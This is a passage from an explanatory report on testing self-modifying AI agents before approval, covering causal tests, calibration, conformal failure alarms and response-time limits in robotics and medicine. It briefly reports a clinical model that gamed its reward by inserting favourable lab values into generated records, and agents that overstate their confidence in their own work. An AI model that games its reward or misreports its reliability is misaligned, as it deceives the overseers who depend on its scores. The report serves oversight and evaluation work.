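Good calibration offers no protection either. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates, for example if 30% of patients with a predicted 30% risk of dying do die. If doctors use that prediction to choose a better treatment, fewer than 30% will die and the prediction becomes wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which stays calibrated after changing who gets treatment can only have changed treatment where the change did not affect outcomes. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature of the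 patient and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. The result is still a problem for any rule that requires a self-modifying agent to retrain whenever its accuracy drops, because the drop may mean that the agent is helping.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* favours a cluster randomised trial, in which some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model and others don't. The difference in patients' average outcomes then measures the effect of using it. The paper also suggests partly fixing the training data by giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This leaves the system with less to learn from and requires a log of which version influenced which decision, though such a log is worth having for a self-modifying agent anyway.

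### What a theorem shows about robust agents

Some researchers argue that a sufficiently robust agent must already have learned cause and effect. Richens and Everitt prove a version of this claim. They measure an agent's failure by its regret, $\delta$, which is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

An agent's regret is the difference between the expected utility, or score, of the best policy for making decisions and that of the agent's own policy. Suppose someone intervenes on the environment, for instance by shifting the value of one variable, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent's regret stays below $\delta$ for every such intervention on every variable, and for every random mixture of them, then for almost all decision tasks of the kind this result covers, its decisions alone contain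 enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The model's errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and they vanish when $\delta$ is zero.

In the proof, an experimenter tests the agent by gradually changing the mixture of two interventions to find the point at which the best decision changes. From many such points, the experimenter can work out the probabilities and the direction of each causal link. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such intervention.

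Besides robustness, the theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well without knowing anything about it. Second, the agent's decision must not change the environment that determines its score. The second assumption holds for a system that sorts patients by risk, but not for one that treats them or moves boxes. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in an industrial plant. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that perform well on average, including agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings.

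Telling the agent what has changed makes adapting easier, but it is a smaller concession than it seems, because any knowledge needed to adapt to a known change is also needed to adapt to an unknown one.

An approver can't confirm that an agent meets the theorem's premise, because nobody can test it under every intervention on every variable, and a benchmark covers only a handful. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a particular agent has a causal model, and an agent that is robust to fewer changes may have learned only some of the causal links. The theorem also doesn't show how the agent stores this knowledge, whether it does anything a person would recognise as reasoning, or whether training will produce such a model. If a drug's effect can't be separated from that of an unrecorded confounder using the training data, more training on the same data won't help.

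### Testing predictions about actions

An approver can still test the interventions that matter most for the job. The simplest test changes one action and holds everything else fixed. *Do-JEPA* (2026) does this in a simulation of a three-fingered robot pushing a block. Both trials in a pair start from the same saved state and use the same commands, except that the first command is mirrored in one of them. The change counts as having an effect if the block's movement differs between the trials by at least 2 mm, and as having none if it differs by 0.5 mm or less. A model that has learned what its actions do should be able to distinguish these cases.

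Many developers also test new robot policies inside a learned world model, which predicts what the cameras would show after each action. The world model needs testing too, because convincing video can still show the wrong consequence of an action. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) measures how closely the success rates of several policies in the world model correlate with their success rates on real robots.

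#### Changing how the world responds

A harder test changes the physics but keeps the task and the robot the same. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm use a world model to plan how to push a box to a target, and it succeeded in 86.7% of runs. When they hid a weight on one side of the box, the success rate fell to zero, although the scene looked the same. When they put a cloth under half of the track to make the friction uneven, it fell to 3.3%.

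Small added networks then learned from three episodes under the new conditions while the original model stayed frozen. The success rate rose to 90% with the hidden weight and 100% with the cloth. This is a good result for learning during deployment, though it covers only one pushing task, with 30 runs per condition.

Their control experiment in simulation is even more useful to an approver. They trained the same kind of correction on the ordinary box and then tested it on the weighted one. It achieved 95% of the reduction in prediction error that a correction trained on the weighted box did for the side camera, and 72% for the wrist camera. But the robot succeeded in only 6% of runs, compared with 72% for the correction trained on the weighted box. So a falling prediction error is poor evidence that an update has learned the relevant physics. The correction trained on the weighted box also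 reduced the robot's success rate with the ordinary box from 85.3% to 54%, so a test of adaptation should include a return to the original conditions.

#### Removing misleading cues

A robot may appear to follow instructions when it is only repeating what it practised in a familiar scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from the tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. OpenVLA-OFT, which scores 97% on the benchmark, still completed 69.1% of the tasks. It could often infer the task from the picture.

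They then gave the robots different, feasible instructions in the same scenes. The best of the three models in their main comparison, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of attempts and performed the old task in 60.9%. When they removed the object used in the old task from one group of scenes, average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%, so the object had been causing many of the failures, but not all.

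In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced success for all four robot policies tested, whereas replacing only the noun often had less effect. The policies were using the language, but on some tasks they hardly depended on the word that names the object. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) masked parts of the camera image to measure how much each part affected the robot's actions. The share of influence that came from irrelevant parts predicted how well a policy would cope with new conditions. An operator could run this check after every update without moving the arm.

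Sainsbury and colleagues ran a similar check on their clinical model by shuffling the events in each patient's history. The steroid effect on glucose that the model correctly predicted fell by half, which suggests that this prediction depended on the patient's condition. The insulin effect that it wrongly predicted barely changed, so that prediction was probably a general pattern learned from the training records.

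### Did the update cause the gain?

To credit an update with an improvement, a team needs to know what would have happened without the update. When an update changes how an agent improves itself, Zhou and colleagues require the old and new improvement procedures to start from the same version of the agent, with the same experience and budget. A team can then freeze one component at a time and see how much of the gain disappears.

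*SelfSearch* (2026) applies this method to coding agents that revise themselves. When the original agent made all the revisions, so that the improver never changed, average success on a set of software tasks was 1.7 percentage points lower with one underlying model and 2.9 points lower with another. Revising the improver therefore seems to have helped modestly, although in one line of agents the unchanged improver did slightly better.

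*Improving the Improver* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote a program for predicting patients' survival. The program's C-index, which measures how well it ranks patients by survival time, rose from 59.11 to 65.38 (50 is chance). The program reached 60.15 when the agent had no history of earlier attempts, 60.59 when it had no analysis of current errors, and 63.24 when it had no analysis of how the program had responded to changes. The three drops from 65.38 add up to about 12 points, roughly twice the total gain of 6.3. The history and the two analyses depend on one another, so nobody can divide the gain among them.

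An edit can also work as intended without improving the whole system. In *DynaHarness* (2026), a robot agent traced many of its failures to how it handled drawers. Changes to that skill passed their local test, but in the first overall comparison the old and new versions both scored 76.0%, so the edit missed the target set in advance.

An agent's improvement can be real but have an unexpected source. Yang and Xu's simulated arm improved mainly because it needed 14% to 26% fewer requests to its language model, so it ran out of its fixed allowance less often. A human-written description of the arm's body helped little. The reduction in requests did not occur with the one other language model they tried. An operator who believed that the arm had learned more about its body might have expected the improvement to persist after a change of model.

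Worse, an update can score well while damaging the knowledge the score is meant to measure. Sainsbury and colleagues tried to improve their clinical model by rewarding it for favourable laboratory values, which their test also measured. The model learned to insert such values into the records it generated for treated patients. It then failed all three drug comparisons it had previously got right.

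Two systems outside robotics and medicine look for causes as part of their update process. *CARE* (2026), for customer-service agents, replays a failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If the cause remains unclear, the system records it as unknown, which helps avoid training the model to work around a broken tool. *AgentX* (2026), which revises recommendation systems, requires each proposed change to come with a prediction of what should appear in the training logs. It did not record a small gain in accuracy because the logs didn't confirm the stated explanation. A one-line correction then produced a gain about seven times as large, with every step confirmed.

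Physical systems can't replay a moment exactly. The warehouse operator could instead switch randomly between the old and new versions on the same arm, within limits that are safe for both, so that packaging, lighting and wear affect them equally.

### Is reliable behaviour enough?

An engineer might object that an agent's causal understanding hardly matters if the agent behaves safely when someone changes the load, the friction or the instruction. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins accurately, but Richens and Everitt cite work which found that it did not improve understanding of how proteins fold.

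The objection is right for changes that someone has tested. All the tests above measure behaviour, and an approver should prefer them to an agent's own explanation of its actions or its scores on written causal puzzles. Language models do well on such puzzles, but researchers disagree about whether this reflects real causal reasoning.

The problem is changes that nobody has tested. The robot in Suliga and colleagues' experiment was reliable until someone added a weight that its cameras couldn't see. No list of tests is complete, and knowing why an agent succeeds helps identify which omissions are dangerous. Richens and Everitt's theorem narrows the disagreement, because an agent that behaved well under every intervention would also have the causal knowledge. An approver can therefore rely on behaviour, provided that the release covers only the kinds of change the agent has faced in tests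 and that the agent is retested after any update that affects those results.

### What law and guidance require

Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined three pieces of official guidance for medical AI: two sets of guiding principles from the US Food and Drug Administration, one on good machine learning practice and one on plans for changing an approved device, and a paper from the European Medicines Agency. All three recommend monitoring after release, but mainly of predictive performance, and the radiotherapy model would have passed that check.

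Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The article addresses the feedback from decisions to training data, but it doesn't prescribe a causal test. A hospital or plant operator that wants the tests described here will probably have to write them into its own contract or conditions for approval.

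## Checking the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty

No set of tests covers everything an agent will encounter in use, so approvers often want the agent to recognise when it is likely to fail, and to stop or ask for help. Many agents can attach a confidence to each action, such as a 95% chance that a grasp will hold. These estimates are useful only if someone has compared them with actual outcomes, and that comparison may go out of date each time the agent modifies itself.

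### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Suppose the warehouse arm can't predict whether a box will slip. If the contents may shift unpredictably during the lift, more data on similar boxes will hardly help. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. If the arm has never handled this kind of packaging, it has epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more training could reduce.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recommend that an agent ask the user when an instruction is ambiguous, but look up a missing fact or defer to someone who knows it. Repeating a measurement can help when sensors or tools are unreliable, and an agent may need to go back and replan when an early mistake carries over into later steps. A single confidence figure combines all these sources of uncertainty, so it can't show which response fits.

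### Reading a calibration table

Calibration is different from accuracy. For example, an agent that succeeds in 60% of its attempts and always states 60% confidence is well calibrated but not very accurate.

In this invented example, the warehouse arm stated its confidence before each of 1,000 picks. Each cell shows how many of the picks succeeded.

| Stated confidence | All boxes | Matte boxes | Shiny boxes |
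|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 570 of 600 (95%) | 490 of 500 (98%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| 80% | 240 of 300 (80%) | 204 of 240 (85%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| 60% | 60 of 100 (60%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

For all boxes together, the arm's stated confidence exactly matches its success rate. But the arm is overconfident with shiny boxes in every row and underconfident with matte ones, and these errors cancel out in the combined figures. The expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, averages the gaps between stated confidence and actual success, weighted by the number of picks in each row. It is zero for all boxes together and 0.165, or 16.5 percentage points, for shiny ones.

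Perfectly calibrated confidences can also be useless. The arm succeeded in 870 of the 1,000 picks, so a confidence of 87% for every pick would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped anyone choose which picks to check. An approver therefore also needs to measure how well the confidences rank successes above failures. The most common measure is AUROC, which here is the probability that a random success received a higher confidence than a random failure. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and Epic's sepsis tool scored 0.63.

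A model can keep ranking cases by risk equally well while its probability estimates become less well calibrated. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) simulates a medical model over 12 months as the frequency of the target disease changes. The model's ranking score stays around 0.83, but its calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12. Chakraborty describes a similar pattern in sepsis warning tools during the COVID-19 pandemic, which underestimated the risk for patients with unusual signs of inflammation. Chakraborty proposes tracking calibration over time, and adding human review or suspending the tool when the error passes a limit set in advance.

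### Language-model agents over many steps

Language-model agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents review finished solutions to 100 programming tasks and estimate the chance that each solution worked. Each agent reviewed solutions written by its own underlying model. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of its solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

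Telling the agents to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. With GPT, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions about equally. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01.

Newer models may be better calibrated, but greater ability doesn't guarantee it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that overconfidence on short programming tasks seemed to decline in newer Claude models but not in newer GPT or Llama models. Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B the same 300 questions. Gemini answered 72% correctly and Qwen 66%, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large.

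Long tasks are harder to predict. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks had an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues found that averaging over a whole run can hide the worst errors in an agent's confidence estimates. They tested the model Qwen3.5-9B on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps and asked it at every step to estimate the chance that the whole task would succeed. Its estimates were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. They found overconfidence late in the run in all four combinations of model and task that they tried.

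The number of steps already taken predicted success better than the agent's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53, because failing runs tended to take more steps. An approver should check whether an agent's confidence score predicts success better than a step count does.

Warnings also have to come early. In the household runs with errors, the agent made its first error about a third of the way through, and its average confidence in that action was 86%. It later undid the damage in about 60% of these runs, but only 10% of them still succeeded, because the repair used up too many steps.

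#### Why step confidences don't multiply

It is tempting to estimate the chance of finishing a task by multiplying the confidences for its steps. This works only if the steps succeed or fail independently. For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, Lin and colleagues give

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

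Suppose a task has two steps, and each succeeds half the time. If both depend on the same unreliable camera, they succeed or fail together, so $\rho = 1$ and the task succeeds half the time. If each step succeeds only when the other fails, $\rho = -1$ and the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two success rates gives 25% in both cases, which is wrong even though the confidence for each step is perfectly calibrated. In the household runs, multiplying the success rates of 50 steps gave a 14% chance of a run without a wrong step, but the actual figure was 27%.

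#### Better estimates

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fitted a small statistical model to 48 features of each finished run, such as how the probabilities of the words the agent generated changed from step to step. On one very hard set of exam questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.656 to 0.031. AUROC, which measures how well the confidence scores separate successful runs from failed ones, rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the method mostly corrected the average level of confidence. It needs word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and a set of runs with known outcomes.

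Developers can also train the agent itself to estimate its uncertainty. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for stating confidences that matched the task's final outcome. Its calibration error on household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and was much less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In tests on recorded runs, a formula using only the step number and output length ranked outcomes at least as well as the agent did in two of three environments.

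Lin and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way may learn to report less uncertainty without resolving its cause. This is a particular risk for self-modifying agents, because an improvement procedure that treats low uncertainty as a sign of progress may keep updates that only make the agent sound surer. Confidence should count in an agent's favour only after it has been compared with real outcomes on a protected evaluation.

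### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a threshold that the error will stay within for a specified share of new cases, called the coverage rate. The method doesn't depend on the agent's stated confidence.

Suppose the warehouse arm predicts where a pushed box will stop, and the operator has measured its error in 200 pushes not used in training. To cover 90% of new pushes, the operator takes the 181st smallest error. If that error is 14 mm, the arm can allow a 14 mm margin around each prediction, and the box should stop within it at least 90% of the time.

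The reason for choosing the 181st is that a new push makes 201 in all. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the $k$th smallest of the old errors is $k/201$. For $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the rule is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 201 \times 0.9 \rceil = 181,$$

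where the brackets mean rounding up. The 180th error would give 89.6%, just short of the target.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the margin will be wide. The guaranteed coverage is an average over all the sets of 200 cases that the operator might have collected. With any particular set, the true coverage will usually be between about 86% and 94%. The guarantee also averages over boxes, so the margin could cover 95% of pushes with matte boxes and only 70% with shiny ones, which still comes to 90% if a fifth of the boxes are shiny. An operator with enough cases of each kind can calculate a separate threshold for each.

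#### Exchangeability

The claim that a new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change the probabilities. In practice, new cases have to come from the same conditions and the same system as the calibration cases.

An update can break this assumption even if it improves the agent. Many error scores depend on a model's features, the numbers its network computes internally. Retraining changes the features for the same situation, so a threshold based on the old scores may not be valid for the new ones. An update can also change the situations that the agent reaches. A faster arm pushes boxes harder, and a more capable one may be given more difficult boxes. The margin would still be 14 mm, but its coverage would be unknown. If the agent has practised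 on the 200 calibration cases, its errors on them will be unusually small and the margin too narrow, so these cases need as much protection as any other test.

### Failure alarms for robots

*SAFE* (2025) applies conformal prediction to robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A small network calculates a failure score from the robot model's features throughout the task. Conformal prediction uses the scores from successful runs to set a threshold for each moment. If the score crosses that threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

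The guarantee limits false alarms. If the operator sets $\alpha$ to 10%, at most 10% of successful runs should trigger an alarm, provided that they are exchangeable with the successful runs used for calibration. The guarantee doesn't ensure that SAFE will catch any failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it. Measuring how many failures SAFE catches requires tests on failed runs.

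On tasks not seen in training, the better version of SAFE averaged an AUROC of 0.78 in simulation, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a real robot arm, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks. The false-alarm guarantee also failed on three of five benchmarks, because the unseen tasks differed from those used for calibration.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to make the detector cope with clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. They collected extra runs with these changes and used them to train and calibrate the detector. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On a physical arm, the average F1 across nine alarm settings rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one robot model and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another.

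But most of those runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. By this measure, the improved detector was still worse than a constant alarm for the first robot model and only slightly better for the second. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may fail under changes that the extra runs didn't include. The method also assumes that the robot's model stays frozen, but a self-modifying agent's model may change.

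Adaptive conformal methods instead adjust the threshold during operation, widening the margin after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. This keeps the long-run miss rate near its target even as conditions drift. But these methods need prompt, reliable feedback on every case, and the margin can stay wrong for a long time after a sudden change such as an update.

### Deciding when to interrupt

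An agent's uncertainty estimate improves safety only if it triggers an action. The agent can ask a question if someone is there to answer it. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm holding a box, but not for a machine keeping a patient breathing or a grid stable. In those cases, a fallback controller, which is a simpler controller that engineers have verified separately, has to take over.

Lin and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on how much an intervention would improve the outcome, not on how uncertain the agent is. In a simple case, let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that an interruption would have avoided. If the probability of failure is $p$, interrupting pays when $pC_M > (1-p)C_F$, which gives the threshold

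$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

Suppose having a worker check a pick costs €2 and dropping a box costs €20. The arm should then call a worker whenever the chance of a drop is above 2/20, or 10%, which means whenever its confidence is below 90%. In the calibration table, that applies to 400 of 1,000 picks, or 800 a day at the arm's usual rate. If the workers can't keep up, they may start approving picks without looking, and the calculation no longer holds.

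The threshold's usefulness also depends on good calibration. When the arm reports 95% confidence for a shiny box, it doesn't call anyone, even though the real chance of failure is 20%, twice the threshold. Over the 100 such picks in the table, the misses cost €360, whereas checking every box would have wasted €160 on false alarms.

A late alarm is worth less. If the worker arrives in time to save only half the boxes, a miss costs €8 and the threshold rises to 20%. Tests of a detector should therefore report how early it raises the alarm as well as how often it is right.

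This trade-off is reasonable for dropped boxes but not for injuries. For injuries, the operator should first set a limit on harm that no saving can offset, and enforce it with a guard that works regardless of the agent's confidence. In any case, a few hundred calibration cases, like 300 harmless picks, are too few to show that an injury is a one-in-a-million event.

### What regulators and standards ask for

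In medicine, Chakraborty notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on adaptive AI doesn't specify how to measure safety over time. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how they measured that accuracy, but it doesn't set a figure for calibration.

Functional safety standards for machinery and industrial plants set numerical limits on how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Good calibration doesn't show that an agent meets these limits, since a perfectly calibrated agent can still fail often. An approver who wants a maximum calibration error will usually have to choose the figure themselves, and should specify the groups, conditions and stages of the task to which it applies.

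### What to recalibrate after an update

The work needed depends on which part of the agent changed. The table follows Zhou and colleagues in separating a robot's models, harness and improvement procedure, and adds changes in the surroundings.

| What changed | What may go wrong | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The features and failure scores shift | Retrain the failure detector and set its threshold from new runs |
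| Instructions, memory or control code | Stated confidence changes, or the agent reaches new situations | Make a new calibration table for each group and stage of the task |
| Tools | Confidence rises more than success does | Make a separate table for tasks that use the new tool |
| Improvement procedure only | Later updates exploit the confidence score | Check that the procedure can't read or change the calibration cases |
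| Only the surroundings, such as packaging or patients | The old cases no longer resemble the new ones | Collect cases under the new conditions |

A new tool's effect on an agent's confidence depends on the type of tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents severely overconfident because the information they retrieved was unreliable. Tools that run code reduced overconfidence because they gave the agents definite feedback.

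Correcting the average level of confidence takes little data. In Lin and colleagues' question-answering test, 25 runs with known outcomes improved calibration about three-quarters of the time, and 200 did so almost always. More data did not make the estimates better at ranking successes above failures. In the household tasks, the stated confidence of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to be higher for failures than for successes (AUROC 0.29). Recalibration reduced its calibration error from 0.65 to almost zero, but only by giving nearly every run the same estimate. An operator who checked only calibration after an update would have approved these estimates, even though they were useless for warning of failures.

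Setting a conformal threshold takes at least 9 calibration cases for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. The warehouse arm makes 999 picks in half a day, so it can recalibrate after every weekly update, although repeated checks make a bad version more likely to pass by luck.

A hospital may have to wait much longer for outcomes. If an agent predicts six-month survival and updates itself every month, each version will be replaced before the hospital knows whether its first predictions were right. Running the new version on old records helps only if its advice wouldn't have changed those patients' treatment. Otherwise, the hospital has to update the agent less often or calibrate it against an outcome that appears sooner.

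## Checking that the agent responds in time

A correct, well-calibrated decision can still cause an accident if it comes too late. A deadline is the last moment when an action can still have its intended effect, such as the moment a box on a conveyor moves out of a robot arm's reach. Latency is the time between an observation and the moment the resulting action takes effect. Every update to a self-modifying agent can change its latency, and some updates make the agent more accurate but slower.

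### Where the time goes

Dong and colleagues estimate the time an agent needs for one decision as

$$T \approx N\,(t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{tool}} + t_{\text{net}}),$$

where $N$ is the number of calls to the model, and the three times are what each call spends on the model, the tools and the network.

Suppose the warehouse arm picks boxes from a moving conveyor and has 2 seconds to decide after taking a picture. The agent makes three calls per decision, and each takes 0.4 seconds for the model, 0.1 for tools and 0.1 for the network, so a decision takes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 seconds. The agent then proposes an update that adds a fourth call to check the planned grasp. The check prevents some bad grasps, and the score rises from 450 to 470 in a simulator that pauses during each decision. But a decision now takes 2.4 seconds, and on the real conveyor the box has gone by then. An update that kept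 three calls but increased the model's reasoning time from 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per call would also fail, because a decision would take 2.7 seconds.

The formula leaves out delays from the camera and the motors. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports measurements from a robot whose model took about 62 milliseconds (ms) per call. Getting the image from the camera into the computer took another 50 ms, and the robot took 15 ms to start following a command. The total delay was about 127 ms, so timing only the model would have missed about half of it.

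### Average and worst-case latency

An agent can meet its time limit on average and still make many late decisions. If the arm takes 1.8 seconds on average but exceeds the 2-second limit once in 100 decisions, it will be late 20 times in a day of 2,000 picks. Each extra call makes a stall more likely. If 1% of calls stall independently, about 3% of three-call decisions contain a stall, compared with about 4% of four-call decisions.

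If a late decision only means a missed box, the operator can decide how many late decisions to tolerate. If a late decision could injure someone, the operator needs a guaranteed maximum response time, which timing tests can't provide. By the rule of three, 3,000 punctual decisions in a row show only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are late. A model that runs in a distant data centre may have no maximum response time, because the connection can fail.

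A timer outside the agent limits the delay a slow response can cause. If the timer runs out before the agent responds, a fallback controller stops the robot arm or takes over. The longest possible delay is then the timer's setting plus the time the fallback controller needs to act, however slow the agent becomes.

### Acting on an old picture

While a model computes, the scene keeps changing. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, measure how old a robot's information is when it acts. Many robot models plan several short movements from one picture, so the last movement relies on older information than the first. If the robot carries out $H$ movements per picture and then waits $L$ time steps for the model, the average age of the picture is

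$$\frac{H-1}{2} + L$$

steps. With five movements of 50 ms each and a model that takes 100 ms, the average age is four steps, or 200 ms. Half of that would remain even if the model answered instantly.

Wen and colleagues then added delays to robot models in simulation, with 200 runs per condition. When the target moved at 0.1 m/s, a 100 ms delay reduced success at setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%, but success at picking up a moving bowl fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%. Setting the bowl down required more precision because the bowl had to land within a zone about 3 cm wide, and at that speed the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms. With almost stationary targets, even a 200 ms delay changed success by only a few percentage points. The operating envelope should therefore include the speed of objects around the robot, since a delay that is harmless on a slow conveyor may be too long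 on a fast one.

### What a paused simulator hides

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared agents in a simulator that paused while they made decisions and in one that kept running. Eight vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, guided a simulated delivery robot along 36 city routes with pedestrians, vehicles, obstacles and traffic lights. At each step, the model received camera images and chose to move up to 4 m, turn or wait. Each model did the most crowded version of every route twice, once in each condition. A run counted as safe only if the robot arrived without a collision, a traffic violation or contact with a hazard such as spilled oil.

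The table's last column shows another test in the running world, with each model's reasoning raised from its default to the highest setting tested.

| | Paused | Running | Running, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 91.3% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Runs completed safely | 19.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 | 62.0 |
| of which during decisions | 0 | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| of which during actions | 3.3 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

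Letting the world keep running while the model chose an action raised collisions 12.3-fold. Completion rates rose slightly, so an approver who looked only at those would have missed the problem. Most collisions happened while the model was still choosing an action. The paused test also ranked the models misleadingly. Grok 4.6 had 2.7 collisions per run in the paused world, fewer than most of the other models, but 78.4 in the running world, the most of any model.

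Continuous contact can count as several collisions, so 40.7 collisions are not 40.7 separate accidents. The pedestrians follow scripts, and real people might step around a waiting robot more often. Only the prompts for the running world included a warning that the surroundings would keep changing and that longer moves carried more risk. In that world, the models chose shorter moves and needed 60 decisions per run instead of 46, which gave pedestrians more opportunities to hit the robot. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of timing and instructions. Even in the paused world, four out of five runs were unsafe or incomplete, so timing was not the only problem.

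#### When more reasoning makes things worse

With more reasoning, the models had slightly fewer collisions while acting but many more while deciding. Fable's average response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. Its progress per decision rose from 1.69 to 1.88 m, but its collisions rose from 19 to 65 per run. An improvement procedure that measured progress per decision would have kept the added reasoning.

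A slower setting can still be safer. Claude Sonnet 5 had 38 collisions per run at its lowest reasoning setting, where it responded in 3.5 seconds, and 21 at its default, where it took 5.2 seconds. GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer collisions at its highest setting than at its default, partly because it needed fewer decisions. Across the eight models, total decision time (response time multiplied by the number of decisions) accounted for 93% of the variation in collisions, compared with 78% for response time alone. Eight models are too few to establish a general rule, but an approver should look at total decision time as well as the time per decision.

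#### When late decisions make a task impossible

A robot that reacts too late can fail at its task, for example by losing the ball in a soccer match, although a delivery robot may bump into people and still arrive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, tested coding agents on 54 simulated tasks in which timing matters, both with the simulation paused while the agent thought and with it running continuously. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 tasks with pauses and 17 without. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4 and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5. Each agent had one attempt per task, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but all three did worse without pauses. Some demanding simulations ran slower than real time, which gave the agents longer to think than they would have when controlling a real robot.

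The agents also worked differently in real time. In a sample of attempts from the whole exam, agents in the paused world controlled the robot directly in 61% of attempts, checking the result of each short series of movements before choosing the next. In the running world, they used a program to control it in 97% of attempts. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, since only the time-critical ones ran in real time. Even so, a paused test may have the agent working in a way it would not use on the job.

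### How far to stay from people

Around people, a slower reaction means that the robot has to keep a greater distance. The current international standard for industrial robot cells, ISO 10218-2:2025, covers this calculation. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formulas moved into its Annex L from an older specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the older specification, which give

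$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + A.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person. $T_r$ is the reaction time, $T_s$ the time the robot needs to stop once it starts braking, and $B$ the distance it covers while braking. $A$ combines the allowances for errors in measured positions and for how far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them. The person keeps walking until the robot stops, and the robot stays at full speed until it starts braking.

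Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that a related standard, ISO 13855, prescribes according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The robot moves at 1 m/s, stops in 0.3 seconds over 0.15 m, and needs 0.3 m of allowances. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the distance is

$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 \text{ m}.$$

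If the robot had to wait for a model that takes 5.8 seconds, Fable's average in RT-SAFE, it would be

$$1.6 \times 6.1 + 1 \times 5.8 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 16.01 \text{ m}.$$

At Fable's highest reasoning setting, the distance would be about 136 m. Even these distances are too short to rely on, because they use average response times and the calculation requires the worst-case time.

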